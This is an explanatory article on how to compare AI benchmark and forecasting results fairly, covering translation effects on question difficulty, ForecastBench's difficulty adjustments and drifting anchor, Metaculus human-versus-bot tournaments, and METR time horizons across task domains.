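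All of this assumes that translation doesn't change difficulty. If translation makes every question 0.2 units harder, the models' estimated ability on the translated questions falls by 0.2 units. This is a bigger problem for the conclusion about culture because the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions. The general questions were translated from English, so a translation penalty lowers the models' apparent ability in the local language. The cultural questions were translated from the local language, so a penalty lowers their apparent ability in English. Subtracting one gap from the other adds the two errors together, so a penalty of 0.2 would create an apparent local advantage of 0.4. That is roughly half of the average advantages, which were between 0.68 and 0.95, depending on how much text is available in the language.

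Native speakers checked every translated cultural question and kept only the good translations, so a large translation penalty is less likely. But an accurate translation can still be easier or harder than the original.

### Questions that change difficulty in translation

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested the assumption question by question. They were looking for *differential item functioning*, which means that a question is harder for one group or in one language than in another at the same overall ability. They gave 102 models the same 250 math questions in 11 languages and proceeded in four steps:

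1. Fit a one-parameter model separately for each language.
2. Rank the questions by difficulty in each language, and use the 63 whose ranks varied least as anchors.
3. Shift each language's scale so that its anchors line up with the English ones.
4. Test whether each of the other 187 questions still differs in difficulty from its English version by more than chance would explain.

Depending on the language, between 34% and 63% of the tested questions differed in difficulty from their English versions, with the highest shares in Swahili and Telugu. The average shift was 1.14 units, either harder or easier. A shift that large changes a 50% chance of success to 24% or 76%.

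These percentages leave out the anchors, which were the steadiest questions, so they overstate the problem for the test as a whole. If none of the anchors shifted, between 26% and 47% of all 250 questions were affected. On a translated version of MMLU, the share of tested questions that shifted ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models that handle these languages better might show smaller shifts.

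The assumption that each question has one difficulty is therefore false for many questions. Zhang and colleagues' averages may still be usable, because if half of the questions become one unit harder in translation and half become one unit easier, the errors largely cancel. The averages are biased when the errors tend to go in one direction.

Anchors can't reveal a change in difficulty that affects every question equally. Suppose translation into Swahili made all 250 math questions 0.5 units harder, including the anchors. The order of difficulty would stay the same, the third step would remove the 0.5, and the change would appear as lower ability in Swahili. Evidence of a uniform shift has to come from outside the models' results, for instance from people who are equally fluent in both languages.

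Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the affected questions. Retranslation is safer. If models struggle with Swahili number words, the questions with the most number words will shift the most, and removing them would hide a real weakness.

### What survives when anchors fail

A bad link between two languages doesn't affect comparisons between models within one language, since every model faces the same translated questions. Model rankings are also fairly stable across languages. Dhar and colleagues used the difficulties estimated in one language to select half the questions, then compared models' ranks on those questions with their ranks on the full test in another language. For models left out of the estimates, the typical correlation was 0.95 on the math questions and 0.88 on MMLU. Choosing questions by average accuracy worked equally well, so these correlations are due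 to the stable rankings rather than to item response theory.

Comparisons of how much two models lose in translation can also remain valid when the translated questions may be harder. Suppose one model's estimated ability is 1.4 units lower in Swahili than in English, and another's is 0.9 lower. Harder translations might explain 0.4 of each drop or none of it, but the first model loses 0.5 more either way. This requires that both models answered the same questions and that translation made those questions equally harder for both. The comparison also has to use ability estimates, because compression can distort a comparison of percentage drops.

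The order of questions by difficulty carries over only partly from one language to another. For the math questions, the rank correlation of difficulty between two languages averaged 0.50, ranging from 0.19 for French and Telugu to 0.72 for German and Russian. Discrimination hardly carried over, with an average correlation of about 0.10. Random error doesn't explain this, since estimates from two halves of the models correlated at 0.61 within a language. On MMLU, selecting questions with the two-parameter model lowered the correlation between model rankings across languages from 0.88 to 0.78. The one-parameter model is therefore the better choice for applying a scale calibrated in English to another language.

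### When one ability isn't enough

A single scale implies that a more able test-taker has a better chance on every question. People and language models break this rule. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ability ranking of people and models can fit both tests.

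*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one, and each benchmark draws on them in different proportions. The abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks for AI agents, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did.

It also needed more data than exists. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the same analysis found different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on the abilities only after the analysts added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, the runs differed on where to place the human groups. In six of the ten, the best models had probably passed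 the average person on abstract puzzles, and in the other four they had not.

A single ability score is a better approximation when only language models are compared. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single general dimension captured only about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker dimension separated models good at agent tasks from those good at vision and math, with Anthropic's Claude models at the agent end.

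Researchers disagree about how many dimensions of ability language models have. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three underlying abilities and another that found one general ability.

Models with almost the same total score can still differ greatly in which kinds of questions they answer well. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,348 models on the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two models based on Llama 3, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers overall, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives and Smaug did better on logic puzzles. A new test with more logic puzzles would favor Smaug even if its average difficulty were the same, and a single difficulty scale can't correct this spectrum bias. The audit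 of MMLU in an earlier section found similar differences between model families.

Some of these differences have little to do with reasoning. Luo and colleagues found two versions of Mistral 7B with nearly equal totals on a task about humorous misspellings of names. One was about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. They then estimated how much each model's score on the whole benchmark depended on which options happened to be correct. When they removed this part from the scores, two models with almost equal totals moved hundreds of places in opposite directions.

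An analyst can check whether one number is enough for a comparison by using the fitted scale to predict each model's score on each benchmark, then comparing the predictions with the actual scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognizing places in images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. When errors like these depend on the test's subject, separate scales for each subject are safer if there are enough results to estimate them. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and math.

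## A worked case of forecasters scored on different questions

ForecastBench compares how well AI systems and human experts predict real events, although most of the AI systems answered different questions from the humans. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs it and issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from public data, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average.

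The human experts are *superforecasters*, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered one set of questions in July 2024. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) found that they beat the best model tested on the same questions by more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). Newer models can't fairly take the same test because the outcomes may be in their training data, so any judgment of whether AI has since caught up depends on how FRI adjusts for question difficulty.

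### Scoring a probability

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Even a perfect forecaster, who knows the exact probability of every event, scores differently on different cases, like the best possible predictor in the earlier medical examples. This forecaster will average 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and 0.09 on events with a 10% chance.

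Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the scale that ForecastBench now uses:

Brier Index = (1 − √average Brier score) × 100

On FRI's index, a perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets 50. When FRI introduced it, the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score of 0.086 became 70.6, and the best models' 0.103 became 67.9. The new scale also moved FRI's projected date for AI parity from March to May 2027, because a straight trend on one scale is curved on the other.

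Differences between questions can easily swamp differences between forecasters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variation in performance on ForecastBench to question difficulty. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models 40 ForecastBench questions. The choice of question explained 77% of the variation in Brier scores, and the choice of model explained 3%. (All seven were strong models, and seven is too few to estimate the model's share well.)

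Murphy's results show what this does to a leaderboard. He tested his own forecasting agent, BLF, on questions from two ForecastBench rounds held two weeks apart. Its index was 71.9 on the first and 74.9 on the second. Two of its rivals had entered only one round each:

| Rival | Round entered | BLF's lead, using BLF's score on both rounds | BLF's lead on the rival's round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
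| Grok 4.20 | First | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Foresight-32B | Second | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |

Restricting the comparison to shared questions halved one lead and enlarged the other. The remaining lead over Grok wasn't statistically significant. Using only shared questions is the best solution when two forecasters have enough of them, but the superforecasters and the newer models have none.

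### Adjusting for difficulty

For dataset questions, FRI uses a *two-way fixed effects* model. It treats every score as a sum:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + random error

All the effects come from one joint fit, as in item response theory. Subtracting each question's effect from the scores on that question and adding back the average question effect adjusts those scores to a question of average difficulty.

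In this invented example, the superforecasters and the newer model have no question in common, but an older model answered all three:

| Brier score | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw average | Adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.03 | not asked | not asked | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Older model | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Newer model | not asked | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

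Judging by the older model's scores, question 2 is 0.10 harder than question 1, and question 3 is 0.20 harder than question 1. Question 2 is therefore of average difficulty, and adding 0.10 to scores on question 1 and subtracting 0.10 from scores on question 3 converts them to that level. After this adjustment, the superforecasters' lead over the newer model shrinks from 0.16 to 0.01. The newer model also moves ahead of the older one, which it had beaten on both shared questions despite a worse raw average.

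The older model serves the same purpose here as anchor items, so an error in its results directly affects the comparison. If a lucky forecast had given the older model a score of 0.05 on question 1, that question would have looked easier. The adjusted scores would have been 0.15 for the superforecasters and 0.13 for the newer model, reversing the ranking.

With hundreds of questions and many models, luck largely averages out, but a steady change in the linking models can still bias the difficulty estimates. An older model's training data stop at a fixed date, so it may do worse on later questions just because it knows less about recent events. Those questions would then look harder than they are, and the newer models that answered them would look better than they are. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent reanalysis of the benchmark's public data and code, reports that FRI limits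 this bias by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

Market questions don't need linking models, because each already has a price that serves as a forecast. On the main (tournament) leaderboard, FRI subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's:

adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

Suppose the market gives an event an 80% chance and a forecaster says 90%. If the event happens, the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, which is better than the market. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17, which is worse. Two forecasters who never saw the same question can then be ranked by how far each beat the market. The ranking assumes that the market is equally hard to beat on every question and date. If markets became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, the newer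 models had a harder task than the superforecasters.

FRI tested the adjustment in a simulation, where the true ranking of forecasters is known. Dominus reports that rankings by adjusted Brier score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted scores. Two other methods that allow for question difficulty fell in between. The correlation was 0.81 for Metaculus's peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question, and 0.78 for a version of the Brier skill score, which compares forecasts with a reference forecast.

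That is good evidence for adjusting but weaker evidence about who ranks first, because two forecasters of similar skill can easily swap places in a ranking that correlates at 0.91 with the truth.

### From a human lead to likely parity

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger introduced the adjustment in *How well can large language models predict the future?* and reported that superforecasters led the best model, GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. The post acknowledges that the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 answered no questions in common, so their relative performance was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

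It also reports that GPT-4.5 mostly copied market prices. Models on the tournament leaderboard receive a recent market price for each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Its good score on market questions was therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill.

The humans were still ahead in April 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives their index on market questions as 80.3, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions to companies and governments, but its point about the choice of questions is fair. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators took this as parity. That leaderboard covers only dataset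 questions, where AI can draw on plenty of historical data, and leaves out the market questions, where the humans' lead was largest. By mid-April, three of the four models had dropped below the superforecasters as more questions resolved.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute's tests of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

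High p-values like these mean the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but they don't rule out a modest lead for either side. FRI described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and warned that its extrapolation from the 2024 human forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that FRI was comparing improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". The superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, but they normally do better in teams that discuss and revise them. A difficulty adjustment can therefore estimate how the 2024 forecasts would rank today, but not how well a team of superforecasters would do now.

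Good Judgment also objected that FRI hadn't examined whether the top systems were copying market prices. Dominus later looked at how much the prices affected scores. FRI had run its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price, so difficulty couldn't affect the result. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9.

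The superforecasters and the AI systems both saw market prices, but the market score mainly measures how much a forecaster adds to a price. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

### An index that fell without new forecasts

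Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell by 4.7 points, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the last step of the calculation, which turns a score relative to the market back into an index from 0 to 100.

On the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved, the superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.0830, and the market's was 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173. Before converting this to an index, FRI adds the market's average error on all the benchmark's resolved market questions. This average is the anchor of the scale, and it changes whenever more questions resolve:

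| | April 9, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters' score relative to the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Anchor (market's average error on all questions) | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum of the two | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for matching the market exactly | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The anchor rose by 37% because the newly resolved questions had been harder for the market to predict. One possible reason is that questions with distant deadlines resolve later and tend to be harder, but the analysis doesn't establish the cause.

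A changing anchor also distorts the gaps between scores. The superforecasters' lead over the market shrank from 4.0 index points to 3.3, although their adjusted score hadn't changed. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With the August anchor, the same performances would make the AI system's error about 33% larger.

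The drift also hid most of the AI systems' progress. The best published AI index on market questions rose from 75.8 in April to 76.6 in August, an apparent gain of less than one point. But Cassi's newer system had an adjusted score of −0.0220, while April's best was about 0.002 worse than the market. On April's anchor, the newer system's index would have been about 81.5, nearly six points above April's best.

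Cassi's newer system put AI ahead of the superforecasters. The change in the anchor didn't affect their order, because the same anchor applies to everyone on a given date. A comparison of two forecasters should therefore use index values from the same day, and a measure of progress should use the adjusted scores or a fixed anchor. Readers can easily miss this on sites that republish the index. Epoch AI's description, for example, calls the index difficulty-adjusted and explains its scale from 0 to 100 but doesn't mention the anchor.

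### Whether the adjustment favors one side

Subtracting the market's error makes question sets comparable only if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. But Dominus found that when the market's squared error was one unit higher, the average forecaster's was only 0.67 units higher. Adjusted scores therefore tend to be better on sets with more questions that the market got wrong.

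This doesn't necessarily mean they have more insight into hard questions. Suppose that whenever the market is at 80%, a cautious forecaster says 70%. If the event happens, the market's error is 0.04 and the forecaster's is 0.09. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.64 and 0.49. From the first outcome to the second, the market's error rises by 0.60 and the forecaster's by 0.40, a ratio of 0.67, although the forecaster has only moved every forecast closer to 50%.

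Dominus therefore repeated the analysis with a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the outcome. He sorted 423,396 forecasts by how close the market price was to 50%. The average forecaster did best relative to the market where the price was closest to 50%, and the adjusted score differed by 0.035 between the extreme groups. That is twice the superforecasters' margin over the market, so a chance difference in the mix of questions could have created or erased their lead.

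The difference in questions mattered very little for the superforecasters. Strong forecasters' results depend less on the market's uncertainty. Among the 90 entries that at least roughly matched the market, the adjusted score differed by only 0.013 between the extreme groups. Dominus used those entries to estimate how the superforecasters would have scored on the benchmark's overall mix of questions. Their adjusted score moved from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a slight improvement. They had answered more questions with middling prices and fewer with prices near 0% or 100%, and the effects of these two differences nearly canceled out.

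This reweighting uses only the market price, so it does not adjust for differences in question subject or changes in market accuracy. The groups were also coarse, and the group nearest certainty contained about half of all questions.

Random error is a bigger problem than the mix of questions. Cassi's system leads the superforecasters by 0.0047 on market questions. The confidence intervals that Dominus gives for the two scores imply a margin of error of about 0.024 for that lead, five times its size. Most of the superforecasters' share of this error comes from having only 57 resolved questions, and testing more models wouldn't reduce it.

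New human forecasts would help more than a better adjustment. FRI planned another superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. If current models answer the same questions at the same time, FRI can compare them with the superforecasters directly, as it did in 2024.

### People and bots on the same questions

In the forecasting platform Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots on shared questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which both teams answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus drew these at random from the questions for the bot tournament and hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them.

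It chose the bot team using only questions that the professionals hadn't answered. If it had used the shared questions, some bots would have made the team through luck on those questions, and that luck would have looked like skill in the comparison.

For a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

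If the bots gave the outcome a 60% probability and the professionals gave it 66%, the score is −9.5. A negative score means the professionals did better. Because both teams forecast the same question, a surprising outcome lowers both probabilities, and Metaculus doesn't need to estimate how hard the question was.

In spring, the professionals' head-to-head lead over the bots was 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that their head-to-head lead was 0.26 points in summer. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together.

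These results are more useful than ForecastBench's for judging whether current AI systems match current human experts. The professionals could also read and discuss one another's forecasts, which partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because in the spring season the professionals had three days for each question while the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes, so the bots might have had newer information.

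In its July reply to FRI, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's professionals as leading in every quarterly competition "by a large margin". The results for the two 2026 seasons came out later, in September and December, and show a much smaller gap:

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
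| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

People and bots are compared directly within each season, but the trend across seasons still depends on the questions. On a nearly certain outcome, the professionals might say 98% and the bots 97%, for a score of −1. On an uncertain one, they might say 60% and 50%, for a score of −18. A season with more nearly certain questions would therefore tend to have a smaller gap even if neither team had changed. The fall from 20 points to about 1 is large enough that better bots probably account for much of it, but Metaculus would need to compare the seasons on a common mix of questions to measure how much.

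## Comparing domains and successive benchmarks

On ForecastBench, the market price indicates how hard each market question is. Software tasks have no such price, so METR measures their difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human completion time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In principle, the horizon does not depend on whether a suite contains mostly short or mostly long tasks. METR has used it to compare models over several years and to compare kinds of work.

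### How a time horizon removes the difficulty mix

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* is the slope. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^*β*. This is the item response formula from earlier, with the logarithm of human time in place of a difficulty estimated from models' results.

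Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.69, so the odds of failure double whenever the task length doubles. It will succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. On a suite split evenly between the two shorter lengths, it scores 65%. On a suite split between the two longer ones, it scores 35%. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the tasks, and fitting the curve to either suite gives the same one-hour horizon. (The model's 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is 15 minutes.)

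The two suites need no tasks in common, because human times link them as anchor items link two exams. An error in the human times therefore biases the comparison, as a bad anchor item would. If the people timed on the second suite worked half as fast as those timed on the first, the model's time horizon would look twice as long on the second suite.

AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for an hour.

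### Time horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure to nine existing benchmarks in July 2025. In software, contest mathematics and difficult science questions, the best models as of about March 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons in visual computer use, where an agent operates ordinary programs and websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. Tesla's driving system improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

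METR relied almost entirely on published scores. Where a benchmark had results for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard subsets, METR estimated both the horizon and the slope. Where only a total score was available, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own software suite, and searched for the horizon that would produce that total. It also accounted for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

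The assumed slope matters most when a score is far from 50%. Take a benchmark of ten-minute tasks on which a model scores 90%:

| Slope | Horizon implied by a score of 90% |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 27 hours |
| 0.6 | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| 1.2 | 36 minutes |

On METR's own suite, this shortcut usually gave estimates within 25% of the full method's. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the true slope is much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut gave a much longer horizon for OpenAI's o4-mini than the estimate based on its separate results for easy, medium and hard problems.

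In some domains, longer tasks are hardly any harder for a model, so a time horizon means very little. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that the model would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that records the length of the relevant parts. Success fell by less than one percentage point with each doubling of that length, which was too small to distinguish from zero. METR left video out of its main comparison.

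Price didn't predict success on SWE-Lancer's paid software jobs either, so METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" in dollars. It suggests instead reporting the share of the available money a model earns, or its plain success rate.

The relationship between human time and model success can also weaken as models improve. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, human time seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did nearly as well on questions that take humans a long time as on quick ones. A time horizon could therefore describe GPT-4 Turbo's performance on this benchmark but not Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

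### How much of the computer-use gap is ability

The human times in this comparison came from very different places:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Source of the human times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's own suite | Software and research | Timed professionals for most tasks, estimates for about 24 of 170 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixes | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
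| MATH | Contest mathematics | One METR researcher's attempts at 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | An assumed division of the exam's 180 minutes |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | The same researcher's rough times from preparing for job interviews |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | The average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld | Visual computer use | The length of recorded demonstrations |

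METR also treated human failures differently across domains. In computer use and mathematics, it lengthened the times to allow for people who fail. People completed 72% of OSWorld's tasks, so METR divided the times by 0.72, making them 38% longer. It didn't adjust the times for its software tasks, where people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Omitting the adjustment everywhere would widen the computer-use gap.

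In mathematics, the adjustment is much larger. METR assumed that the slowest of the exam's 15 questions takes about 24 minutes, five times as long as the fastest. It also assumed that a student who scores about 10 out of 15 solves this question, the last on the exam, only one time in ten. The adjusted time for the question is then about four hours. A top student would need far less time, so the mathematics horizon depends heavily on which level of student METR assumed. The similar horizons in software and mathematics are therefore weak evidence that models are equally good at both.

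The people in OSWorld's demonstrations may already have known which buttons to press, while METR's software professionals were new to each task. If a newcomer would take three times as long as the demonstrators did, a 50-fold gap would shrink to 17-fold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's software data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3. Errors of that size in opposite directions in two domains would combine to a factor of 5.3, but a 50-fold gap would still be more than ninefold.

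So most of the evidence points to a real weakness, but a narrow one may account for much of it. OSWorld's developers examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of them. Clicking takes a person about a second, so human time hardly registers it as a difficulty. An employer who wants to know whether an agent can do office work should count the whole gap, since a missed click ruins the task. The gap is poor evidence that the agent plans office work badly. (Clicks may not be the whole story, because horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure.)

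Another reason not to read "50 times shorter" as "50 times worse" is that METR's curve assumes every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, which may not hold. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models, replacing this straight line with a flexible curve that can only rise. Their version predicted results on unseen families of tasks better on all 12 measures they tried.

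The new curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute software task is, on average, only slightly harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If one model has a horizon of 2 minutes and another has a horizon of 100 minutes, the gap is 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings, but 3.9 of those doublings lie in the flat stretch. Nobody has drawn this curve for computer-use tasks, and it may be flat over a different range or not flat at all.

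Errors in human task times usually affect growth rates less than they affect the horizons themselves. If all the human times in a domain are three times too short, every model's horizon is also three times too short, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that varied with task length would affect the doubling time, for instance if METR had assigned its fastest people to the hardest tasks. METR's finding that computer use was improving about as fast as software is therefore more reliable than its finding that computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

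### Benchmarks and real work in the same domain

A gap of similar size appears within AI research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons derived from benchmarks with data on real research tasks inside two companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, which would put their 50% horizon on this work at a few hours at most.

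Naam's ratios are rough because the benchmark side is extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index to METR's scale, and the company side covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Still, two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* lists some ways METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. Few of them penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource, and their environments rarely change unless the agent changes them. METR has scored its tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, and agents did worse on the messier tasks. Adjusting for human time does not account for this added difficulty.

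*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon averaged over these tasks and ordinary coding would depend on how many of each METR included.

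### How much the choice of tasks matters

In late January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in its suite that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, fixed or removed faulty tasks, and switched to different testing software. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 existing models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Two models' horizons are therefore comparable only if they were estimated on the same version of the suite.

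The effect is greatest for the strongest models, because few tasks are hard enough to test them. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, mainly in cybersecurity and machine learning. Solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training it on these two kinds of work, without making it better at other long tasks.

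In its March post, METR names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite and 7 hours 11 minutes on only the private tasks. Most of that difference came from a public set of five machine-learning research tasks, including one on which Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is especially good at this kind of task, in which case each horizon is correct for the tasks it was measured on.

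Easy tasks can also distort the horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new record was strictly better. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so the few in the real record flatten the curve and move the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks.

A common slope for all models prevents this, because with the slope held fixed, an extra success can only raise a model's horizon. The common slope also predicted unseen results better than the other alternatives METR tried, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it outperforms METR's standard method on nearly every measure. A common slope is the better choice for comparing two models whose records on easy tasks differ.

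### Benchmarks made of tasks that models fail

Developers of new benchmarks often keep only tasks that current models get wrong, because otherwise the benchmark would be nearly solved when it was released. METR explains in its January post that it, too, mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. Models score lower on such benchmarks than on earlier ones even when their ability hasn't changed.

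Take 1,000 invented tasks and a model that solves 67% of them. A developer keeps only the 330 that it fails:

| Stratum | Original tasks | Success rate | Tasks the model fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| Medium | 300 | 60% | 120 |
| Hard | 200 | 20% | 160 |

Easy tasks made up half of the original set but make up only 15% of the new one. Suppose a second model has the same success rates as the first but makes its mistakes on different tasks. It will solve 45 of the remaining easy tasks, 72 of the medium ones and 32 of the hard ones, for a score of 45%, which is 22 points lower than on the original set solely because of the selection.

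Direct standardization to the original mix brings the score back to 67%, because the second model's success rate in each stratum hasn't changed. Researchers tested this kind of correction in 2023, using several methods of constructing adversarial benchmarks and a population-based measure of difficulty. They recovered performance on the original mix, provided the harder tasks had come from the original distribution.

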